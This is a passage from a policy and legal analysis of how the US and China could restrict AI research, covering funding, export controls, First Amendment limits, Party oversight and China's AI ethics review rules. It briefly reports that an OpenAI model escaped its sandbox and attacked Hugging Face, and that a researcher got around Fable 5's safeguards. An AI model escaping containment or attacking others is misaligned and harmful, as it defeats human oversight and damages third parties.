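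The next day, CAST's *Statement* (2026) announced two penalties. CAST would no longer accept applications for money to attend NeurIPS 2026, and would spend the funds on Chinese conferences or on foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars. It would also stop counting papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 as representative achievements when their authors applied for CAST's own projects. However, it would still recognise a paper's influence if a Chinese scientific society had evaluated it.

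The organisers backed down within hours. They blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, apologised, and said that only organisations on the narrower list were barred from submitting. CAST's announcement came shortly before the reversal, but its influence is unclear. The organisers already faced resignations, refusals to review and anger from researchers in several countries, and they could drop the wider rule without breaking American law.

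CAST did not lift its penalties after the apology. A Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared that others would consider it "politically incorrect" and that it would hurt their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in different places and had different priorities. CAST's formal penalties covered only its own travel money and projects, so these researchers seem to have been guessing what universities and other funders would do next, and a Chinese funder may therefore be able to influence many more people than it pays.

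### Did Chinese researchers stay away?

The published submission totals for 2026 do not separate Chinese authors from the rest, so they do not show whether the warning worked. Before the warning, 41% of 10,280 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025 worked in China, according to a Carnegie study that 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) summarises.

The totals make a mass withdrawal unlikely. *AI顶会正在悄然改变* (2026), an article in the Chinese science newspaper 中国科学报, reports that researchers are presenting nearly 8,000 papers at this year's conference and that attendance may pass last year's record of 26,400. The main programme had about 5,300 papers in 2025, though the two counts may not cover the same parts of the conference, and submissions were already growing fast. But if most authors in China had stayed away, other countries would have had to make up an enormous shortfall.

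At least one prominent Chinese scientist, Liu Tie-Yan, the founding head of Beijing's Zhongguancun Academy, is scheduled to give an invited talk at NeurIPS 2026 in Sydney on 8 December. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) celebrates him as the first person working at a mainland university or research institute to give such a talk at the main venue. This coverage would be odd if he were defying an official boycott. It is more likely that the authorities had lost interest in enforcing it, or that CAST had never meant to do more than withhold its own support.

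Another conference, IJCAI, is a rough comparison. The China Computer Federation moved it from the top grade to the second in a ranking that Chinese universities use for promotions and bonuses. Researchers in China still sent more than 4,000 papers to the 2026 meeting in Bremen, over 60% of the total, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. The article concludes that people have overestimated the ranking's influence. That may be right, but many authors could have submitted before they heard about the downgrade. Visa refusals may have had more effect than the ranking. A member of the programme committee said that the German consulate in Guangzhou had refused many applicants, and the reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants than the 669 who had registered.

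Even if all Chinese researchers had obeyed CAST, this would only have shown that they will give up one conference when others are available. A scientist who abandons a research topic after several years of work loses much more.

### Other funders, other cities and jobs in industry

Federal agencies paid for about 55% of research at American universities in fiscal year 2023, while companies paid for about 6%. Companies could not replace federal money across all of science, but they could easily do so for the AI projects that interest them. Some already give universities chips and cloud credits. If NSF refused to fund a professor's work on a promising training method, the professor could take it to a company that would profit from it, and NSF would have no further say.

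In China much of the competition comes from other parts of the state. In March 2025 Zhipu, the Beijing company that was BAAI's partner on GLM-130B, raised more than a billion yuan from investors including Hangzhou's city funds, another 500 million from a state-owned group in Zhuhai, and 300 million from Chengdu. Shenzhen has offered AI developers up to 500 million yuan a year in vouchers for training models. Local officials want successful AI firms in their own cities, so a team that Beijing's science commission turned down could get support from another city.

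This rivalry weakens a single ministry or city more than it weakens the national leadership. Hangzhou can ignore a Beijing district's funding decision, but it could not safely ignore the national leadership's instruction to stop supporting a kind of research. The leadership would have to send that instruction to every province and check that local investment funds obeyed it. American federal agencies have no equivalent power over California's bond money or a private donor.

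Researchers can also leave for companies. In 2022, about 71% of new AI PhD graduates from American and Canadian universities went into industry, up from 41% in 2011. In China, Yang Zhilin worked on BAAI's Wu Dao models before he founded Moonshot AI. A funder that makes a topic impossible to study at a university may simply send the best researchers to companies, where they will have more chips.

A funder that withholds a grant may also lose track of the research, because a professor who then joins a leading AI company no longer has to describe the next project in a 15-page grant proposal. These companies no longer publish their most important results, Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington told *Nature*, in comments carried by 中国科学报. The newspaper reports that university researchers still write most of the papers at NeurIPS, while people at OpenAI and Anthropic are authors of only 0.3%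 of this year's.

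## Legal limits on restricting university research in the United States

Suppose a professor and two doctoral students at an American university are studying how a language model could improve its own training. A donor paid for their four GPUs, so they have no federal grant to lose. Federal officials decide the work is dangerous and order the group to stop such experiments and publish nothing about them. The group challenges the order in court.

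The judge would first look for a law that allowed the officials to give this order. If there was one, the judge would then decide whether the order violated the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech.

### The search for a statute

Federal agencies have only the powers Congress gives them, and Mark and Scher conclude that no existing statute lets an agency classify AI research or require approval for new models in general.

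Part of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, relied on the Defense Production Act. The act lets a president put military orders ahead of private ones, punish the hoarding of scarce materials and demand information from businesses. These powers help the government obtain what it needs. Officials could perhaps use the act to ask what the four GPUs were doing, but not to have them switched off.

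Two older secrecy laws are even narrower. The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials keep an invention secret even if its inventor never took public money, but it works through patent applications, so a professor can avoid it by not filing one.

The Supreme Court has also made it harder for agencies to apply old statutes to new problems. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required agencies to have clear permission from Congress before settling questions of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher have no doubt that a licensing scheme for AI models would count as a major question. An order against a few university experiments is a much smaller matter, and government lawyers could argue that the 2022 ruling does not apply.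 They would still have to cite a statute that authorizes the order, and the judge would interpret it independently.

Congress could pass a law restricting AI research like the one it passed for dangerous pathogens, but it has not done so. The federal "select agent" rules apply to anyone who holds certain viruses, bacteria or toxins, no matter who pays for the work. Laboratories need advance permission for a few kinds of experiment, such as making some of these germs resistant to the drugs used against them.

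A new statute might not work quickly, because a major agency rule normally takes seven months to a year to review, not counting the time to write it. The White House reviews the draft for up to 90 days, the public comments for 30 to 180 days, and the White House then reviews the final version for up to 90 more. Congress can waive these steps, and courts sometimes let an agency skip the comments in an emergency. Mark and Scher cite a 2003 rule on revoking pilots' licences for security reasons, which judges upheld even though it came well over a year after the attacks of September 2001.

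### Running experiments and publishing them

Courts would treat a congressional ban on experiments very differently from a ban on papers. The Supreme Court has never held that scientists have a constitutional right to experiment, and governments already restrict research on people, animals and germs. Publication is speech, and Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research, though they think commercial research might get less protection.

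| What the order forbids | How a court would probably see it | What the government would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Running the experiments | Conduct, or a limit on speech unrelated to its message | An important public interest and a ban substantially related to it |
| Releasing source code without a licence | A licensing scheme for speech | Clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court and good reasons for any refusal |
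| Describing the method in a paper | A ban on speech before publication | That publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
| Releasing trained weights | Unsettled, and perhaps closer to a machine part than to speech | Possibly no more than for the experiments |

Courts could apply a stricter test to limits on experiments if officials chose their target because of the ideas involved. A judge would be suspicious of an order that stopped one professor's experiments on political bias in language models but let others run the same code for a different purpose.

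The test for blocking publication of a paper comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop the *New York Times* from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government has met that test at least once, in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge could rely on the Atomic Energy Act, and nobody disputed how destructive a hydrogen bomb is. The order lasted only about six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

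Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI, which would make a similar order hard to defend. Officials could now make a better case, at least about cyberattacks. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found security flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades.

But Mythos is a frontier model, and in the hypothetical case the government would have to show what damage one university paper would do. A method that makes training 20% more efficient leads to harm only if someone adopts it, trains a much larger model, and misuses that model or loses control of it. A judge would struggle to call that damage direct or immediate. The government would have a far easier case against a paper with working instructions for breaking into power stations.

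The government would have less to prove if it required a licence to release certain dangerous systems but did not restrict papers. Even under strict scrutiny, the most demanding ordinary test, it would need a compelling interest and a narrowly written rule, but not necessarily evidence of an imminent disaster. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think that AI-assisted biological weapons would fit this precedent better than the more abstract fear of losing control of AI.

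### Bernstein's encryption code

The best-known case about academic code began in the early 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. He had described it in a paper and in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The government regulated encryption as a kind of weapon at the time, and the State Department told him he needed an export licence. Bernstein sued, arguing that he could not teach the method, present it at conferences or discuss it online without official permission.

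A district court agreed that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. In 1999 two of three judges on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld that ruling. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and they objected that officials could refuse a licence without firm standards or proper court review.

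The case is a weaker precedent for the professor than its fame suggests, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place. Mark and Scher incorrectly write that the government withdrew the case before it could reach the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court has still not decided whether software is speech.

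The Ninth Circuit judges also limited their ruling to source code. It does not cover object code, the version that a computer runs and that people can hardly read. Mark and Scher put model weights in the same category as object code, because people don't use billions of numbers to explain ideas to each other. They think the code that trains or runs a model is more like Snuffle's source code.

The comparison between weights and object code is reasonable, though some researchers study weights to find out how models work, and publish them so that others can check the results. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections.

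Later courts often accepted that code can be speech but still ruled for the government. In 2001 another federal appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges agreed that the program expressed ideas, but decided that the law was aimed at what the program did. Courts have used similar reasoning about files for 3D-printed guns. A court could therefore allow the professor to publish a paper but not to post a finished program that carries out the method.

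### Conditions on federal grants

Officials have more freedom to restrict research that the government funds. NSF could fund a project on medical imaging and forbid the team to spend the grant on self-improving models. The Supreme Court upheld a similar limit on family-planning clinics in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), though it added that the government has less power to use funding to control speech at universities.

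In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require health charities to adopt its position on prostitution as a condition of a grant, because the requirement controlled what they said outside the funded programme. By the same logic, NSF probably could not make a professor with an NSF grant promise not to publish donor-funded work on self-improving models.

A ban on publishing is legally risky for the government even when it funds the research. NIH offered Stanford a contract for research on an artificial heart device, on condition that the scientists get approval before publishing preliminary findings. Stanford refused the condition, and NIH awarded the contract elsewhere. A federal district judge ruled in 1991 that the condition was unconstitutional, but other judges do not have to follow that ruling.

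Officials must also state their conditions clearly and may not use them to punish speech, which was one reason Harvard won its case over frozen grants. If a condition is lawful, a university that falsely certifies compliance may owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, which also rewards employees who report the fraud. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) warns that new security terms in grants increase this risk.

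### Directive 189

President Reagan set the basic policy for federally funded science in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189. Officials knew that Soviet-bloc intelligence services were collecting American research, but a study for the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation had found that universities and open publication were a minor source of leaks.

In the 1985 directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, Reagan told agencies to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research meant basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security required control, the agency was supposed to classify the work, and to decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. Agencies also had to review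 existing grants from time to time.

The policy is still in force, but it gives the professor little protection. It covers only federally funded research, a president can replace it without asking Congress, and it allows restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", which include the export-control laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article published at the time in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive contained a loophole.

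Classifying the professor's work would not help officials much either. Under rules that President Obama issued in 2009, they may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which normally excludes donor-funded research.

### The fundamental research exclusion

Export law contains a similar protection that does not depend on federal funding. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover information as well as goods. Showing technology to a foreign student in the United States can count as an export, known as a "deemed export". Without the protection, some professors would need a licence to discuss their own experiments with foreign students.

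The fundamental research exclusion is that exception. In BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the text of the rule, technology or software falls outside the regulations if:

- it comes from research in science, engineering or mathematics
- researchers in the field ordinarily publish such results and share them widely
- the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so
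- they have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons

According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies for the fundamental research exclusion from export controls even if no journal ever accepts it. The University of Utah's *Policies & Compliance* states that the exclusion covers work by foreign nationals on American campuses.

A laboratory can lose the exclusion by signing a contract that lets a sponsor approve publications or limits the citizenship of team members. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* warns its staff against accepting either term. BIS does allow a sponsor to check that a paper does not reveal the sponsor's trade secrets, and a university to delay publication briefly to protect a patent. Federally funded work under specific security controls can also qualify for the exclusion once the researchers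 have met those controls and are free to publish.

The exclusion covers the results of research but not everything used to produce them. SLAC's *Fundamental Research*, guidance from a federal laboratory at Stanford, points out that controlled technology remains controlled when researchers use it in an open project. If a company lent the professor the secret weights of a controlled model, a foreign student might need a licence to handle them, even if the group planned to publish all its results.

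eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, another part of the regulations, also removes unclassified technology and software from export control once they are published, meaning that anyone can get them and pass them on freely. Posting them on a public website is enough. The exceptions are files that a machine can use directly to make a gun and some encryption software.

Neither rule mentions model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a control for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports that it did not cover open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind this control. Weights that a university posts for anyone to download would therefore most likely count as published technology or software.

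These rules can discourage researchers from withholding dangerous results. If the professor withholds a method because it seems too dangerous to release, BIS says it can become subject to export control, which generally doesn't apply to a method posted online. The professor may still not need a licence, because BIS requires one only for certain technologies, destinations and users. But a university lawyer who wanted to avoid all risk would have a reason to recommend publishing the method.

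### Pressure from research security

Directive 189 and the exclusion are both based on the assumption that open science helps the United States more than it helps rivals. Officials and members of Congress have become less sure of this, mainly because of China. Near the end of his first term, President Trump told agencies to protect federally funded research from foreign governments, and the Biden administration later required security programmes at universities.

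According to Mayer Brown, the NSF introduced conditions in 2025 that limit awards for people and institutions linked to certain foreign talent programmes and require research security training. In early 2026 the Education Department opened a new website for reporting foreign gifts and contracts, and the Pentagon announced tighter security for the fundamental research it funds.

House committees published reports in September and December 2025 on American universities' work with Chinese partners. Bills introduced in both chambers that September would end federal funding for fundamental research done with a broad group of Chinese institutions, including any university that supports national defence. Congress also considered but did not pass a proposal that would have required universities to track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report any later work with listed foreign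 organisations.

Nearly all of these measures concern who takes part in the research. The hypothetical group could satisfy every one, however dangerous its experiments, if its members were American and had no foreign partners. If the measures spread, they could also weaken the exclusion, because more grants might include the publication or nationality limits that put it at risk.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

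On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invited AI developers to show advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to get two models withdrawn.

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use. Soon afterward, an Amazon researcher found a way around these safeguards and Amazon's chief executive told officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic then received a letter requiring it to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States.

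HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the US government directive. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other companies' public models could also find.

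On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government.

Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, with which it privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that such letters are fairly common for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but that nobody had seen one this broad. Commerce cited two provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, so it is an odd basis for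 a rule that also covered a Canadian engineer in California.

Lawyers disagree about how strong the government's case was. Its main difficulty is that a customer who types a question into Fable never receives the model itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS said using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

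Commerce could reply that someone who asks a model enough questions can use the answers to train a copy, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. He argues that some of a model's answers, such as help with building a cyberweapon, could count as controlled technology. That would support blocking those answers, but to justify banning all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards did not work.

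Anthropic negotiated rather than suing. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, filed a lawsuit on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a judge may have little left to decide. Such challenges are also difficult because Congress exempted export controls from most of the usual rules on public comment and court review. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute.

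### A similar letter to a university

If the Commerce Department sent the professor a letter like the one Anthropic received, its effect would depend on what the professor's group had made and what the group planned to do with it.

If the group had trained a model and intended to release it, the professor could rely on the exclusion even before publication. The rule depends on what the researchers intend and are free to do, not on whether officials think the model is too capable for anyone to publish responsibly. If the group had decided to keep the model private, a letter would be much more likely to succeed. The weights would be a clearer target than remote access to Fable, since anyone who handles them has the technology itself.

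Even then, the letter would not stop the research, because export controls restrict transfers. The professor and any American students could keep training the model on their own machines. Likewise, the order to Anthropic did not forbid American employees to use or improve Mythos.

A foreign student could lose access, however. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving foreign employees direct access to weights is probably a release under the regulations, and the same reasoning would apply to a student working on a model that did not qualify for the exclusion. This would affect students on visas but not permanent residents. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) cites a count in which more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. A letter about one student might be a nuisance, but it could end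 the project in a group whose two students were both foreign.

Once the group had posted its method or weights online, the regulations would no longer cover the files, so a letter would come too late. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) concludes that export controls can reduce the risks of published weights only at certain chokepoints.

Commerce could try to close this gap by changing the regulations. It already treats some gun files as controlled even when anyone can download them, and it could add a similar exception for a class of AI programs or weights. That is probably the quickest way to impose something like the hypothetical order, at least on publication. It would also recreate the dispute over Snuffle, in which an academic needed an export licence to post code online.

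### Universities in the new AI laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no general exemption for universities. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Several universities have far higher revenue, but none is close to the compute threshold. The law requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not let officials forbid an experiment.

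The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did not treat accredited colleges and universities as large developers "to the extent that such colleges and universities are engaging in academic research". This wording exempted only their academic research, and a university that sold access to a large model could not easily call that academic research. The governor signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in 2027.

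The June federal executive order led to a framework for reviewing "covered frontier models" before release. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes a description of them as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" today's most advanced ones. That would exclude anything a typical professor could train. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the administration had still not published the framework and that its coverage was unclear.

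Members of Congress proposed three larger bills in late 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law. Because they are aimed at frontier AI, they probably wouldn't cover a group with four GPUs, even without an exemption for universities. A law about approving models also wouldn't necessarily cover a paper that describes a new training method.

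### Political suppression and dangerous research

There is a good argument for leaving the professor this well protected. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled research grants on topics it disliked, and officials with a general power to ban "dangerous" AI research could likewise use it to block studies of bias or misinformation. Such an order could end a project even if a court later overturned it, as a cancelled grant can.

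Anthropic's other dispute with the government supports this argument. The company had refused to let the military use its models for fully automated killing or mass domestic surveillance. In February and March 2026 President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it.

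The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record that officials submitted to justify the government's measures against Anthropic "slim". The judge had already temporarily blocked some of the measures, and in August she ruled against the government, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A narrower case was still pending in another court. If judges had simply trusted the officials, Anthropic could have lost much of its business for disagreeing with them.

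But the same protections would apply if the officials were right about the professor and the group had found a cheap way to turn an ordinary open-weight model into one that could attack hospitals' computers. The government would have no clear power to stop the experiments, and an export letter would leave the American members free to continue. The government could ask a court for an emergency order against publication, but it would have to persuade a judge before one of the students uploaded the paper, and uploading takes a few minutes.

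Officials would probably do better by phoning the university. Anthropic obeyed the June letter within hours despite doubts about its legality, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may get better results by cooperating than by suing. A university president with hundreds of millions of dollars in federal grants at stake would have a strong reason to lock the professor out of the building. This pressure is fast, but it would be less effective if the professor kept a copy of the code at home, and it would work just as well against research that was merely unpopular.

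A law modelled on the pathogen rules would be a better basis for restraint. Congress could require approval for a few named kinds of experiment, whoever funds them, without restricting the publication of papers. The list would be hard to write, because a dangerous AI experiment is much harder to define and recognise than a virus.

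## Party control, ethics review and research exemptions in China

China already has a list of this kind for AI. Since December 2023, its universities, institutes and companies have had to put ethically risky AI projects through a review, whoever funds them, and three kinds of project have needed a second review by outside experts. The government issued separate rules for AI in April 2026. A Chinese official who wanted to stop an experiment could instead act through the Communist Party's own organisation inside the country's universities and state-backed institutes.

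### Party committees and appointments

A public university in China has a president, who manages teaching and research, and a Party secretary, who heads the university's Party committee. The Higher Education Law puts the president under the committee's leadership. The committee also decides who runs the departments. At 31 leading universities, including Tsinghua and Peking University, the central leadership chooses both the president and the secretary. Radio Free Asia reported in January 2024 that Tsinghua and several other universities were merging the president's office with the Party committee's office.

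The committee gives the Party a way to influence professors that Washington lacks. The secretary can speak to a dean, who has a say in a professor's promotion, laboratory space and number of doctoral students. A professor who objected would be unlikely to win in court, since the Party also leads the courts. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* describes the ministries above the universities similarly, with the Party holding the real political power, partly through committees inside state organisations.

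However, a party secretary can only stop a project they know about, and a small project running on four GPUs is no easier to notice in China than in the US.

The Higher Education Law does not cover BAAI or the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which are not universities. Much of what people believe about the Party's control of these institutes is inference.

| Means of control | What is documented | What outsiders have to infer |
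|---|---|---|
| Party organisation | The science ministry's 2019 guidance requires one at every new-type institution | Whether it has any say in research topics |
| Choice of director | Both institutes got new heads in 2024, and the guidance gives the choice to a board | Who made these decisions, and whether officials could have vetoed them |
| Money | Local governments may tie support to performance reviews | How quickly a city could cut off an institute |
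| Dissolution | The founders may dissolve an institute | Whether they could do so over the board's objections |
| Computing power | Both institutes train large models | Who owns the machines and could order staff to switch them off |
| Stopping one project | An institute's ethics committee may suspend or end it | Whether officials have ever told a director to drop one |

Given the documented powers, Beijing or Shanghai could very likely replace an uncooperative director. It is less clear how far an order would reach. To stop BAAI's part-time scholars, officials might have to repeat the order at Tsinghua, Peking University and every other place where the scholars work.

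### Secrecy and travel

China's state secrets law, revised in February 2024, lists science and technology among the fields that can contain secrets. The law is not limited to government-funded research, whereas American officials normally cannot classify donor-funded work. A Chinese agency could block publication of a training method by declaring it secret, but the laboratory could still use the method.

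People who work with state secrets need permission to go abroad, and their travel and employment remain restricted for a time after they leave the job. The authorities have reportedly gone further with AI researchers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2025 that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. People who went anyway were supposed to report their plans beforehand and describe the trip afterwards. *The Information* reported the same month that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

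Both reports relied on unnamed sources and mainly concerned companies, so they are weak evidence about BAAI or the Shanghai laboratory. There is also no general travel ban, since the head of Beijing's Zhongguancun Academy is due to speak at NeurIPS in Sydney this month. Travel limits could still make other kinds of restraint more effective, because a Chinese researcher without a passport has fewer places to continue the work than an American professor, who can move to a company or another country if a project loses its funding.

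### A project under the 2026 ethics measures

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued the AI ethics measures on 3 April 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes an unofficial English translation. Older rules for all the sciences took effect in December 2023 and still apply to anything the AI measures do not cover. They are available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025).

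Suppose a team at a state-backed institute in Shanghai wants to study how a language model could improve its own training, as the American professor did. The team's leader first assesses the risks and decides whether the project needs a review. The measures apply to AI research that may endanger human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. A leader who sees the project as a way to save computing time could honestly conclude that it endangers none of these.

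If the leader applies, they send the institute's ethics committee a plan covering the algorithms, data, tests, funding, staff and expected uses. The application must also assess the risks and explain how the team would prevent or respond to an emergency. An institute without a suitable committee can send the application to an outside service centre.

The committee needs at least seven members, some of them from other organisations, and at least five must attend the meeting. They must include experts in AI, its applications, ethics and law. Approval requires two-thirds of the members present, so if five attend, two can block a project. Members must consider, among other things, whether people can control the system and intervene in its operation, so they would have good grounds to refuse a model that rewrites its own training code.

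The committee has 30 days to approve the project, approve it with changes or reject it, but can take longer for complicated cases. A rejected applicant has three working days to appeal. After approval, the committee normally checks the project at least once a year and may suspend or end the work if the risks have changed. Projects with no more risk than everyday life can go through a simplified procedure with two reviewers.

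Some projects then need expert re-examination. The official list has three categories:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise society
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health

For these projects, a new panel of at least five leading specialists, along with experts in ethics and law, checks the committee's decision. No one from the institute's committee may take part. Two-thirds of the panel must agree, and the applicant should hear back within 30 days. The committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion and checks the project at least every six months.

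Universities and institutes directly under central government bodies apply to a ministry for this second review. Others apply to the provincial authorities, which are probably the Beijing government for BAAI and the Shanghai government for the Shanghai AI Laboratory. If so, the city government that supports each institute also chooses the experts who review its riskiest work.

### Research missing from the list

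The list does not specifically include large training runs, self-improving AI or capabilities useful for weapons, though some of this work might still qualify. Officials could put a large language model in the second category because it can write persuasive political messages, but the experts would then mostly examine its influence on the public. They might never review a model that could help design a pathogen if its developers kept it inside the laboratory.

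The three categories repeat the AI entries on the 2023 list almost word for word, so officials added no new kind of AI research in two and a half years of rapid progress in the field. The other four entries on the 2023 list concern artificial species, human-animal embryos, changes to human embryos' genes, and brain implants.

China's industry and science ministries publish the list of research that requires expert re-examination, and may change it whenever they need to. They could quickly add every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP without waiting for the legislature, whereas American officials would need an act of Congress to impose such a requirement.

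### Evidence of enforcement

A researcher who starts a project without the required approval, goes beyond what the committee approved or forges documents can face penalties under other laws, and prosecution if the act is a crime. But the institution investigates violations by its staff first. A higher authority takes over if the institution or its head is the suspect, and the funding body handles cases involving government-funded projects.

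The AI measures are new, and the industry ministry launched a pilot programme for ethics review only on 9 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched pilot programme for ethics review* (2026). Institutions must register their committees and high-risk projects on a national platform and report to it every year. They do not have to publish individual decisions, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a committee rejects projects or approves them all.

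There is better evidence that Chinese regulators can control public services. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, issued rules on AI companions and other humanlike services, to take effect on 15 July. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba announced they would switch off the custom agents in their popular apps Doubao and Qwen by that date, and that Tencent had already removed a similar feature in June. The companies seem to have removed more than required, which suggests they took the rules seriously. But officials can't check an unpublished experiment as they can an app, by opening it on a phone.

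### The exemption for research not offered to the public

Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces China's earlier AI rules, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, to the Party's long-standing worries about what people create and share online. It also describes how academics, journalists and company researchers helped shape those rules.

The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment, which the service must pass, and to file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The measures do not apply to companies, universities, research institutes and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

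An institute could therefore train a very large model and use it internally without applying for approval under these rules. It would lose the exemption if it offered the model to the public as a chatbot. In August 2023, the Shanghai AI Laboratory was among the first eight organisations to get permission to release a chatbot publicly, along with companies such as Baidu and ByteDance.

The exemption makes sense if the main danger is what a chatbot might tell millions of people, but less sense if a model could cause harm during testing. Graylin and colleagues recount that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, a closed test environment, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An accident like that can happen whether or not the developer has opened the model to the public.

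Exempt research still needs ethics review, which can be stricter than for a public service. A project that needs government approval or registration may skip expert re-examination if the officials also check its ethics. A laboratory that keeps its model private does not qualify for this exception. However, only the institute's own committee has to approve the model unless it falls into one of the three listed categories.

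A general AI law could change this. The national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but had not published an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. A recent amendment to the Cybersecurity Law directs the state to support AI innovation and strengthen ethics and safety supervision, but sets no detailed duties for researchers.

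### The draft export controls of October 2026

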